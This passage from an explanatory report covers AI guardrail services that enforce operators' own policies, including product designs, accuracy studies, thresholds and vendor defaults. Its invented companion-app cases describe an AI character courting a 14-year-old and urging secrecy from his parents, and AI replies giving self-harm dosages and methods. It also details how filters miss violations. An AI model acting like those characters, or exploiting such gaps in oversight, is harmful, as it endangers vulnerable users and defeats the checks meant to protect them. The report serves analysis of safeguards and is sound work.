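# AI guardrail services that enforce the customer's own rules, and who is responsible for the gaps

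## What is a guardrail service, and who writes its rules?

An AI guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs against a set of rules and can block whatever breaks them. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer for IBM, uses the word more broadly to include cleaned training data and network access controls. A guardrail service is software of the first kind that one company supplies and other companies connect to their chatbots and agents (AI systems that act as well as talk, for instance by sending emails or querying a database). The rules make up the guardrail's policy, which may be a few settings, a list of ticked categories or several pages of prose. In many services the customer decides what goes into the policy and the supplier provides the software that enforces it, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for a harm that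 the rules did not stop.

Five parties have a stake in each conversation. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The operator builds a product on that model, such as a bank's help-desk chatbot or an app in which people talk to an invented companion, and offers it to users. The guardrail vendor is a separate company that sells the checking software to the operator. The user talks to the product and may never learn that a vendor is involved. The fifth party is anyone outside the conversation whom it can still hurt, such as a user's parents or someone whom a user harasses with text that the AI wrote. The operator normally has a contract with the vendor, but users and outsiders normally don't.

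The roles can overlap. OpenAI develops models and also publishes a free checking model for other companies to use, which it described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

### Where the guardrail sits

With a service such as Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard), the operator's app usually passes the user's message to the model, which writes a reply. Check Point's documentation page *Guard API Endpoint* recommends that the app then send the exchange to the guardrail before the user sees the reply. The guardrail runs the checks the operator has selected and returns a result with a field named "flagged", which is either true or false. The app then responds as its programmers specified, for example by withholding the reply, warning the user or raising an alert inside the company.

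An operator can also have the user's message checked before the model reads it. If the AI is an agent, the service can also screen the commands it sends to its tools. Other vendors check less. ZeroDrift, a startup, checks only the outgoing messages that companies' AI agents write, according to Gillin (2026) in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*.

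In Check Point's design, the vendor's software checks messages and the operator's software does any blocking. According to Check Point's *Policies*, an operator that receives a flag can stop the message, ask the user to confirm, or "do nothing and just log it". OpenAI likewise lets developers decide whether and how to use its checking model's conclusions.

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so an operator has to choose whether to show text before the guardrail has finished checking it. Holding back the whole reply until the check is finished gives the most accurate result but the longest wait. The operator can instead release each sentence as it clears, or show text immediately and delete the reply if it is flagged, though the user may already have read it. Checking unfinished text can also cause false flags. In Check Point's example, "I like to kill" is flagged,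 but the full sentence, "I like to kill time by playing video games," is not.

### Why operators want their own rules

A dating app, a bank and a security laboratory could all buy the same guardrail, but they would need different rules. Adults on a dating app flirt, sometimes sexually, so a filter that blocked all flirting would defeat the app's purpose. Its operator is more likely to worry about strangers asking users for money. A bank could block flirting altogether, but would worry about its chatbot promising a customer a guaranteed investment return, one of Gillin's examples of a message that ZeroDrift's customers might want to block.

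Check Point's *Custom Guardrails* gives the example of a rule against destructive database commands such as DROP TABLE, which deletes a table of data. The rule also fires when somebody merely asks what DROP TABLE does. Hardly anyone at a bank's help desk would notice that mistake, but it would be a constant problem for the staff of a security laboratory, who regularly ask about malicious code.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoPE* that one platform may forbid content that another permits or even promotes. A profit-seeking platform might restrict what annoys advertisers, they write, while a community-run one might restrict what makes its members feel unwelcome. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which offers a guardrail built on this idea, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants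 to find posts about cheating in the game, a category that a general list of harms is unlikely to include.

Writing the rules is also a burden, and it often falls to companies with little practice at it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can leave gaps in protection. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools, adds that most platforms, especially smaller ones without a safety team, have no library of well-tested policies to draw on.

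### How much control the operator has

Guardrail services differ in how much of the policy they let the operator write. In the most limited arrangement, the operator only chooses among categories that the vendor has defined. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes filters of this kind. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, and "prompt attack", an attempt to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The operator chooses how to apply these categories, but Amazon decides what counts as an insult. The choice of vendor also determines part of the operator's policy, because vendors define different categories. Microsoft's comparable filter has four, including one for self-harm, which has no separate category in Amazon's list.

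A second kind of control is the threshold, the confidence score above which the guardrail flags content. Check Point's service has four settings. L1 is lenient and produces very few false alarms, while L4, which the company labels "paranoid", misses very little but flags a lot of harmless content. The setting determines how strong the evidence must be before the software reports a violation, but doesn't change what counts as one. Krantz and Jonker note that a low threshold over-flags safe content and a high one lets some risks through.

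Operators have the most control when a service lets them write the policy in ordinary language, as Zentropi's current model does. It has no built-in categories. The operator submits a written policy with a piece of content, and the model returns 1 if the content meets any of the policy's criteria and 0 if it meets none. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model's documentation, tells customers they are "not stuck with anybody else's definitions, including ours". Operators who write their own policy may still have to choose a threshold. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide to the previous version, explains that the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and that an operator might choose to act only on scores above 0.8.

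Most products mix these arrangements, and some make it unclear who wrote a rule. A Check Point customer can describe a custom rule in plain words, and an AI assistant turns the description into the rule that runs. ZeroDrift goes further by using a language model to pick out sentences that look like rules from policy documents the customer already has. The customer then selects which to enforce and how. If the model overlooks a rule in a staff handbook, the guardrail won't have it, even though the customer wrote it. The customer can inspect the extracted list, but missing rules are harder to spot than incorrect ones.

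### The companies selling it

The businesses that specialise in this are young. Moonbounce, founded in Oakland, California, in 2024 as Clavata, launched under its present name in April 2026 with $12 million in funding. Its chief executive, Brett Levenson, used to head Meta's Integrity unit. In its launch announcement, Moonbounce listed as customers Civitai, a site for AI-generated content, Dippy, a companion app, and unnamed dating platforms, and said it handles 50 million pieces of content a day. It also promised that teams could write, test and deploy a policy in days or weeks instead of months. Customers write their policies in a simple notation of labels, rules and exceptions. In Moonbounce's example, an education platform flags sexual vulgarity but exempts sexual terms in a scientific or medical context.

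Zentropi released its current model in May 2026, with weights that anyone may download and a hosted version with a free tier. ZeroDrift released Guard for Agents, the service that reads policy documents, on September 2, 2026, at one cent per check. Three weeks later it released a family of models for the same work. Most of these models apply prebuilt rules from American financial regulation, and the largest also enforces a company's own policies, according to Gillin (2026) in *ZeroDrift launches three models for real-time AI compliance checks*. In August, ZeroDrift had told customers to treat its software as a way to reduce risk, with no guarantee that it would catch every violation.

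Lakera was an early specialist in protecting chatbots from manipulation. Check Point, an established cybersecurity company, now offers Lakera's product, and the product's privacy data sheet still includes the name Lakera Guard in brackets (Check Point, 2026).

### Three kinds of gap

In this invented example, a company operates a companion app, where users chat with an AI character that remembers them and acts as a friend. The company buys a guardrail service and writes its own policy, which bans explicit sexual content and instructions for self-harm. The policy does not mention romantic talk with minors, because nobody at the company thought of it.

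A 14-year-old boy tells his AI companion his age and complains about school. Over several weeks, the character says it is in love with him and asks him to keep the relationship from his parents. No message is sexually explicit or touches on self-harm. The guardrail checks each message and correctly finds no breach of the policy. This is a missing rule, because the policy doesn't cover the harm that occurred.

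A woman tells her AI companion that she wants to die and names a medicine she has at home. Later she asks only "how many?", and the companion replies with a number. The policy clearly forbids that reply, but the guardrail checks it without the rest of the conversation and lets it through because a number alone looks harmless. This is a misapplied rule, meaning that the policy covers the harm but the guardrail classifies the content wrongly. This could happen with a real product. Check Point warns customers that a custom rule checks one message at a time and cannot depend on anything said earlier, and it advises them to use its ready-made detectors for harmful content instead.

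A man asks his companion outright for ways to injure himself, and the character gives him instructions. The guardrail detects the breach with high confidence, but the operator has left the service in the trial setting it chose at launch. Check Point calls this setting Detect mode in its own service. In that mode the "flagged" field is always false, whatever the detectors find, so that an operator can watch how the guardrail performs without blocking anyone. The app receives "false" and delivers the message. This is an unenforced result, meaning that the guardrail detects the breach but the settings or the operator's software let it through. An app that receives "true" but has no code to act on it would fail in the same way.

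The operator in the third case was not necessarily reckless. Check Point tells customers to run new custom rules in Detect mode before they switch to enforcement. The operator followed that advice at first, but then mistakenly left the rules in Detect mode.

The woman and the man both get a dangerous answer. The operator could find the man's conversation among the service's recorded detections, but the woman's and the boy's would look like ordinary traffic.

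The remedies differ too, and each has a drawback. A rule for the boy's case was available for free in the teen-safety policies that OpenAI released in March 2026, which include one on romantic or violent roleplay. To apply it, though, the guardrail would have to identify the user as a child, and a service that checks only outgoing messages would miss any message in which he stated his age. The vendor could impose such a rule on all its customers, but they had wanted to write their own policies. The model developer could train the model to refuse, which would protect users of every app built on it but might also take away something that other operators legitimately want.

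In the woman's case, the vendor could supply a check that reads whole conversations, or the operator could add a second check. ZeroDrift charges a cent per check, so a second check would cost an app that sends a million replies a day another $10,000 a day. A stricter threshold would cost less, but would probably silence some people who only want to talk about grief. The man's case looks the cheapest to fix, since Check Point lets an operator change modes without changing its code. But once a rule is enforced, every false alarm interrupts a real user, which is why operators put off enforcement. Which party could have prevented each of these failures, and what would it have had to give up?

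## How does a service turn a customer's rule into a decision, and how often is it right?

The companion app that let the number through had the right rule, but its guardrail misapplied it. Vendors and university researchers have measured such errors at rates from about 3% to more than half of cases, depending on the rule and the design of the test.

### From a written rule to a score

A fixed-category classifier is a model trained to detect a fixed list of harms its maker chose. OpenAI explains that a company builds one by gathering thousands of examples, labeling each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and training the model on the labels. The model never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy bans threats but allows jokes about boxing, the model learns the exception only if the examples include such jokes. If the company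 changes its policy, it has to train the model again.

A policy-reading classifier takes the policy *p* and the content *x* as inputs and returns a score *s(x, p)*, usually between 0 and 1. The guardrail flags the content when the score is at least the threshold *t*. A fixed-category classifier's score depends only on *x*, because its maker set the policy during training. With a policy-reading classifier, the operator can change *p* by editing a document and *t* by changing a setting, without retraining the model.

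The score often comes from the way language models choose words. Before writing a word, the model gives each candidate a raw number, and a standard formula turns those numbers into probabilities. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, spell this out for their open-source guardrail, whose first word is always "safe" or "unsafe". If the raw number for "unsafe" is *u* and the raw number for "safe" is *v*, then

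*s* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*v*))

With *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, the score is about 0.73. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would flag that message, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. Wang and Li offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as presets and label the last "high". This is the most lenient setting, because a message needs a higher score to be flagged, but an operator could easily mistake it for the strictest.

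### Verdicts with reasons and without

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. The developer gives the model a policy and the content to judge, which can be a single message or a whole chat. With the whole chat, the model would receive the question "how many?" together with the messages that make it dangerous. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy in ordinary sentences before it gives a verdict. It follows the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

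The written reasoning is most useful when a verdict looks wrong. A developer can look for the clause the model misread, reword it and run the same content again, which OpenAI presents as the way to improve a policy. OpenAI says in its model card that the reasoning is for developers and safety staff and should not be shown to ordinary users. Developers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high; higher settings are more thorough but slower.

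In its own accuracy test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. Both sizes scored higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. But on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher.

OpenAI acknowledges that a fixed-category classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, especially for complex risks. It also acknowledges that the reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a platform's content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. To reduce the load and the delay, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look, and it sometimes sends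 a reply before Safety Reasoner has finished checking it.

Some newer products omit the explanation to save time. Decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API return a verdict in a fixed format with a probability but no written reasons, according to Rao (2026) in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*. When a verdict is wrong, the operator has to guess which clause of the rule caused it.

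### Making a model follow the policy

A model that receives a policy may still ignore it. Language models have learned a general sense of what counts as hateful or obscene, which often gives the same answer as the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed the training of CoPE, Zentropi's model, so that this shortcut would fail. They showed the model the same post under policies that contradict each other. One hate-speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A post containing a subtle slight would then violate the first policy but not the second, and a model that only recognises hateful-looking posts would mislabel it under one of them.

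For each of seven topics, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some topics they also made small edits to every version, such as taking one group off the list of protected groups, which gave them roughly 15 to 25 policies on a single topic.

All this depends on policies that have one right answer for each post. An operator could borrow the team's method for finding vague wording. The team wrote a policy, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and used an AI labelling tool to judge the same posts under both versions. If the wording were perfectly clear, the two sets of labels would match. Where they differed, a person read the posts, found the ambiguous phrase and fixed it. The team repeated this process until the labels matched closely.

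Each finished policy defines the harm, lists violations and exceptions, and gives some borderline examples. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups" is inadequate because the model can fall back on a general notion of what is offensive. A usable rule defines its terms and lists the groups. The team also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which is a serious restriction for some customers. For example, a bank can ban the phrase "guaranteed return", but enforcing a ban on misleading statements requires facts that aren't in the text.

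### Accuracy on single posts

Most studies of guardrails report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the guardrail catches. F1 combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is low whenever either one is low.

Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) report that the first version of CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. CoPE scored 90% on toxic speech, 89% on sexual content and 88% on self-harm, where it tied with GPT-4o. It scored only 73% on harassment. GPT-4o did far worse on harassment because it caught only 17% of the cases in the test, although every post it flagged was harassment.

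Zentropi tested its current model, CoPE-B, against newer rivals in May 2026. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the models, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and LlamaGuard 4, a fixed-category classifier from Meta.

| Topic | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | LlamaGuard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
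| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Zentropi wrote the policies, decided the final labels and sells one of the models tested, so its model's three-point lead over GPT-5.4 doesn't mean much. LlamaGuard 4's last place on every topic is more informative, though Meta is hardly to blame, since it built the model for a different list of harms. The scores for toxic speech show why following the policy matters. Zentropi's definition of toxicity covers only incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but only 41% of its flags were right, probably because it also flagged rude posts that the policy allows.

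An operator would do better to look at precision and recall separately. On self-harm, CoPE-B caught 94% of violations, and 91% of its flags were right. On harassment, it caught 96%, but only 57% of its flags were right. On violence, it caught about four in five violations. Zentropi discourages customers from using the model for high-stakes decisions without human review.

These numbers are also too imprecise to justify two decimal places. The published recall figures for violence all match fractions with a denominator of 39, so the test probably contained only 39 violating posts, in which case each post changes recall by 2.6 points. Scores also depend on how the posts are labeled. The first CoPE model scored 91% on hate speech in the 2025 paper, but the same model scored 81% on the 2026 test, which used revised labels.

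### Accuracy on long rulebooks and conversations

Zentropi's tests apply a policy on one topic to one piece of text. A business is more likely to have a list of unrelated rules and a chatbot that might break any of them mid-conversation. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test for that situation. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, and the rest at the bank Capital One.

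DynaBench's test set has 543 conversations between users and business chatbots, each with its own policy. Half of the policies have ten rules or more, and the longest has 91. The guardrail has to determine whether the chatbot broke any rule in its policy. Many of the rules have nothing to do with safety in the usual sense, such as "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days". Some require counting. One chatbot must connect a user to a human agent once the user has said "representative" four times, but not before.

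Hoover and colleagues wrote a short description of how each chatbot would follow or break its policy, then used language models to help turn the descriptions into dialogue. Human reviewers checked the labels of 25 test conversations. They always agreed with one another and agreed with the official label 96% of the time. This is reassuring, but 25 is a small sample.

The team's model, DynaGuard-8B, reached an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 70.1%, and LlamaGuard 3 scored 13.1%, even though the team had put the policy into the field that LlamaGuard provides for custom categories. GuardReasoner, another safety classifier, had the highest average of any model on six standard safety tests, at 81.5%, but scored 22.0% on DynaBench. How well a model spots what most people consider harmful is evidently a poor guide to how well it applies a customer's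 rules. The same caution applies to the average F1 of 87.1% that Wang and Li report for OpenGuardrails on English prompts, because they measured it on standard safety collections and not on policies that customers had written.

DynaGuard did have an advantage, because the team trained it on tens of thousands of conversations similar in style to those in the test, though none of the test rules appeared in the training set. Training of this kind raised the F1 of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on DynaBench from 26.7% to about 75%. Written reasoning added very little, as DynaGuard-8B still scored 72.5% with its reasoning switched off.

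### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A guardrail can score well on such a test without using the policy much. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, checked for this in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which changes the right answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with no guardrail training, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36%, so in most cases it kept flagging content that the remaining rules allowed.

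Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the decisions, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator could therefore make a guardrail like this less accurate just by sorting the rules in a policy document alphabetically.

Their own model, LPG, is meant to give the benefit of reasoning without the wait. For each training example, a larger model writes an analysis of the user's real intent and which rules apply. LPG learns to compress that analysis into ten internal steps without writing them out. It then writes only a short verdict that names the broken rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". An average check took 748 milliseconds, compared with about 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

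The paper's headline figures are 84.5% average accuracy and 77.9% average F1, but each is the mean of two very different results. On GuardSet-X, a collection of policies and violations, LPG scored 96.9% on both measures. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, its accuracy was 72.2% and its F1 only 58.8%. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on the altered DynaBench was 71.8%, and the 0.4-point difference is smaller than the measurement uncertainty Li and colleagues report. LPG had trained on other examples from both GuardSet-X and DynaBench. On PolicyGuardBench, a test of web-browsing agents that LPG had not trained on, it scored 77.9%, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 87.8%.

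The result on the altered DynaBench is the more realistic guide for a customer with a long list of unusual rules. But the test policies came from researchers who had tried to remove ambiguous rules. A service would probably be less accurate with a policy that a small company wrote in an afternoon.

### What happens when the customer edits a rule

Vendors promise that customers can change a policy whenever they like. Hu, Jing and colleagues, who work at two universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and at the company ModeIO, tested this in *Jev-Guard* (October 2026). Jev-Guard is a small decision model that checks what AI agents are about to do. Its policies form a tree whose main branches are content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. The model picks a branch at each level until it reaches one of 73 endpoints, each with its own rules and labels, and then judges the action by those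 rules.

Jev-Guard was right in 93.72% of 7,033 cases. A model of the same size that writes its verdict as text took almost nine times as long and scored 93.36%, which Hu and colleagues treat as a tie. Jev, the commercial product whose design they followed, scored 75.89%, but it did not have the same training on these kinds of tasks.

Jev-Guard did very poorly on some kinds of cases, which the overall figure doesn't show. In a larger set of tests, it correctly judged whether code was vulnerable for 96.9% of single pieces of code, but for only 50% of a set of code pairs, no better than chance. On 107 cases about HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, it was right 39% of the time. In another test, the researchers gave it 50 unsafe cases from across the tree, and it called 27 of them safe. It often made mistakes even after choosing the right endpoint. In 41 compliance cases from that test,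 it found the correct policy every time but misapplied it in 23.

Hu and colleagues then edited the rules without changing the model. One edit cut the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30, so six actions that had been legal now broke the rule. Jev-Guard gives two separate answers, "compliant" or "violation" and "safe" or "unsafe". After the edit, it still labeled all six actions "compliant", but it also labeled them "unsafe". It wrongly labeled six other actions "unsafe" too, although they kept data for 14 days, which both versions of the rule allowed.

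Changes to the list of categories caused more errors. When the researchers deleted a category and told the model what to use instead, accuracy across 24 actions fell from 96% to 50%. Reversing the order of the list without changing any definitions lowered it to 75%. When they split one category into finer ones, the model mislabelled all four actions that depended on the new distinction, including reading a password file, which it labelled "Benign workspace action". The researchers acknowledge that these samples are small, but an operator who adds a rule and retests only old examples would miss this kind of failure, since most of the old examples still pass.

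Editing Jev-Guard's rules also may not change what it blocks, because a separate step makes that decision without using the rules at the tree's endpoints. Hu and colleagues have a good reason for this design, since a security analyst may need to save a phishing email as evidence and shouldn't be stopped automatically because the system recognises it as phishing. But the design also allows an unenforced result, in which an operator tightens a rule and the diagnosis changes as intended, but the system blocks exactly what it blocked before.

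### Setting the threshold

A service turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, which someone has to set. Check Point offers four levels, from the lenient L1 to the "paranoid" L4. L2 produces some false alarms, and at L3 customers should expect false alarms but very few misses. Higher levels use lower thresholds, so the guardrail flags content on weaker evidence. L4 is the default, so a customer who never changes the setting gets the most false alarms.

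Check Point also provides a simulator that applies all four levels to a customer's past traffic and compares how much each would have flagged. If L2 would have flagged 2% of messages and L4 would have flagged 6%, the operator knows how much more often L4 would interrupt users. The comparison doesn't measure how many of the extra flags would be right, so somebody has to judge a sample of the messages by hand.

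Many operators probably skip this step. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a guide to using these models for automated testing, has noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A vendor's upgrade can also change how strictly a rule applies, even if the customer changes neither the rule nor the threshold. Zentropi warns customers that CoPE-B is on average more confident than its predecessor, so a threshold tuned for the old model won't transfer, and tells them to recalibrate on a labelled sample of their own traffic.

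In Check Point's Detect mode, "flagged" is false whatever the level, but the operator's app can still request a breakdown with each result. The breakdown, which the mode doesn't affect, lists the detectors that ran, with "detected" set to true for any that fired. Check Point recommends switching to Detect mode as a quick way to stop blocking users temporarily while the customer studies the false alarms and adjusts the policy.

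### Fifty million checks a day

An example shows why an operator might want to stop blocking or choose a more lenient level. Suppose a guardrail makes 50 million checks a day, the volume Moonbounce reports for its service. For illustration, assume that 1% of the messages break the policy, and that the guardrail catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

There are 500,000 violating messages, of which the guardrail catches 475,000 and misses 25,000. There are 49.5 million harmless messages, and 5% of them makes 2,475,000 false alarms. Of 2,950,000 flags in total, about 16% are correct. In general, if *v* is the share of traffic that violates the policy, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless messages that the guardrail flags, then

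precision = *vr* / (*vr* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

which here is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16.

This guardrail gives the right verdict on 95% of messages, but five out of six of its flags are wrong because violations are rare. If half of the messages broke the policy, as in a typical test set, its precision would be 95%. (Of the 743 DynaBench training conversations that human reviewers checked, 344 contained a violation.) A vendor's published precision is therefore of little use to a customer who doesn't know how common violations were in the test. Overall accuracy can be even more misleading, since a guardrail that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of this traffic.

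For each violation that gets through, 99 harmless messages are flagged. If the app blocks every flagged message, it blocks almost 2.5 million harmless ones a day. If the operator hires people to check the flags first, at 30 seconds each, it needs about 3,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Users complain about false alarms, which also show up on a dashboard, but the 25,000 missed violations look like ordinary traffic until somebody gets hurt. An operator that responds to the errors it can see will raise the threshold for flagging a message.

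Suppose the operator switches to a more lenient threshold, and the guardrail now catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages. False alarms fall by 90%, but misses quadruple to 100,000 a day. The operator could instead keep the strict threshold and send every flagged message to a slower, more thorough model, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. If that second model confirmed 95% of the true violations and cleared 90% of the false alarms, the operator would have the same number of false alarms as with the lenient threshold and fewer than half as many misses.

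| Arrangement | Violations caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 475,000 | 25,000 | 2,475,000 | 16% |
| Lenient threshold | 400,000 | 100,000 | 247,500 | 62% |
| Strict threshold, then second model | 451,250 | 48,750 | 247,500 | 65% |

The second model would have to make almost 3 million checks a day, and users would wait longer for some replies. Its figures may also be too favorable, since both models may well misclassify the same messages. Still, the comparison suggests that raising the threshold is seldom the safest way to reduce false alarms, though it is often the cheapest.

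### What the tests count as correct

All of these studies that use written policies measure how well a guardrail agrees with the policy, not whether the policy is any good. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that it is "immaterial to the training process" whether a policy's answers are wise or practical, as long as the answers are clear.

In the deletion test in Li and colleagues' paper, the researchers remove the rule that a message breaks. The correct verdict then becomes "safe", although the message is as harmful as before. By that standard, a perfect guardrail would pass every message that the companion character sent to the 14-year-old, because his app's policy had no rule against them. DynaGuard-8B tends to keep flagging content after the relevant rule is removed, which the test counts as an error but which might have protected him in that app.

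The same behavior would anger a hospital that had removed a rule so that its chatbot could discuss anatomy. A guardrail that receives only the policy and the message can't tell whether the customer left a rule out on purpose, as the hospital did, or never thought of it, as the companion app's makers did.

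## What applies when the customer has written no rule?

A guardrail can't determine why a rule is absent, so the vendor has to decide in advance what the software will do when there is no rule. Some vendors supply a default policy that applies until the customer changes it. Some also impose a floor of rules that the customer cannot switch off. Others apply no rule.

### What the vendors' defaults are

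Check Point has the strictest default. An operator's app should label each request with a project ID, which determines the policy the service applies. If the label is missing, the service runs all of Check Point's ready-made guardrails at L4, the most sensitive level. These guardrails cover prompt attacks, harmful content, personal data and unknown links. Check Point calls this "secure by default" but tells customers to set up their own policies to avoid a high rate of false alarms. Lakera's guide for companies testing the product also recommends using a recommended or custom policy instead of this default. The vendor evidently expects customers to replace the default quickly.

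OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default at all, so a developer who supplies no policy gets no check.

Microsoft assigns a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 to models on its Azure cloud platform unless the customer picks another. It blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity or above, in both users' messages and the model's replies. Severity measures how bad the content is, whereas Check Point's levels measure how sure the detector is. In Microsoft's examples for self-harm, the filter allows a message from a person who describes thoughts of hurting themselves and asks for advice, because it rates as low, but blocks text that recommends a way to self-harm, which rates as medium.

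Amazon's customers start without a guardrail and build one themselves. AWS's *Create your guardrail* requires at least one filter, but a list of banned words counts, so a guardrail could block only the names of competitors. According to *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, the customer sets the filter for each harm category to None, Low, Medium or High, and chooses whether to block what it finds or only detect it.

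Google leaves all five adjustable filters (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks) off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to its *Safety settings*. Google, which develops both the models and the filters, gives as its reason that the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* adds that the "Off" setting returns no scores, so an operator that never changes the settings will have no filter results to review. A code reference on the same page still marks blocking at medium as the default, so a programmer who read only that part would wrongly believe the app had a filter.

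| Service | If the operator sets nothing | What any operator can change | What it cannot switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | All ready-made guardrails at L4 | Which guardrails run, and how sensitively | No stated floor |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No policy, so no check | Everything | Nothing |
| Microsoft Azure | Four harms blocked at medium severity and above | The severity level for each harm | The most severe content in all four, unless Microsoft approves |
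| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail | Filters, strength, and whether to block | No fixed filter in the settings |
| Google Gemini | Adjustable filters off | The level for each category | Child safety and other "core harms" |

Microsoft's overview of guardrails mislabels the Low setting. It calls the setting "Least restrictive", but also says it flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the setting that blocks the most. An older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, correctly describes Low as the strictest setting. An operator that relied on the overview's label could loosen its filter while trying to tighten it.

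### Which rules the operator cannot remove

Google's lists of the harms it always filters for all include the sexual exploitation of children, but otherwise differ. Google Cloud says its fixed filters target child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for app developers, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. An operator deciding which rules it still has to write would reach a different answer depending on which list it used.

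Microsoft's floor is broader. Any customer can move the threshold for the four harms up or down, but only approved customers can turn these filters off or set them to label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for approval, and Microsoft says "it is not possible to become a managed customer" at this time, so a new company cannot remove the floor. It can still go below the default by raising the threshold from medium to high, which needs no approval. The filter would then let through some advice on self-harm but still catch instructions for suicide. Customers can also switch off other default filters without approval, such as the one for copyrighted text, though they can lose some legal cover by doing so.

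Amazon contractually prohibits the use of AWS's AI services to harm or abuse a minor, including by grooming. It also reports that it blocks exploitative prompts and responses. The prohibition gives Amazon grounds to act against a customer, but by itself it doesn't stop a message.

A vendor that lets anyone download its model can't enforce a minimum set of rules. Users can run gpt-oss-safeguard or Zentropi's model, for example, with whatever policy they like.

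### When a custom policy removes the default

A default policy does little for an operator whose own policy is incomplete. Check Point's default applies to requests that carry no project ID. The companion app's operator has a project and a policy, so its requests get only that policy. An operator that forgot the project ID would have more guardrails running than one that wrote its own rules and missed something.

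Microsoft's service for AI agents has a similar problem. A guardrail that the customer assigns to an agent "fully overrides" the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter, but the agent's guardrail filters violence only in user messages and replies, so the service doesn't scan the agent's tool calls for violence.

Amazon opened a different arrangement for large customers to general use in April 2026. A company's central security team can attach one guardrail to every account in the organisation, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) explains. Individual departments and apps can add their own, and the service enforces all of them together. A department that forgets a rule still gets the central team's version. The customer sets this minimum for itself, so it only helps if the central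 team thought of the rule. But the same method would work between a vendor and its customers, with the vendor's default staying in force wherever the customer had not expressly replaced it.

### Who is the author of a rule that software drafted?

Few operators start from scratch, because vendors offer ready-made policies. Lakera introduced five that customers can switch on with one click, including one for public-facing chatbots and one for staff tools. Lakera recommends that customers start with a trial that blocks nothing, then block leniently, and then tighten the policy.

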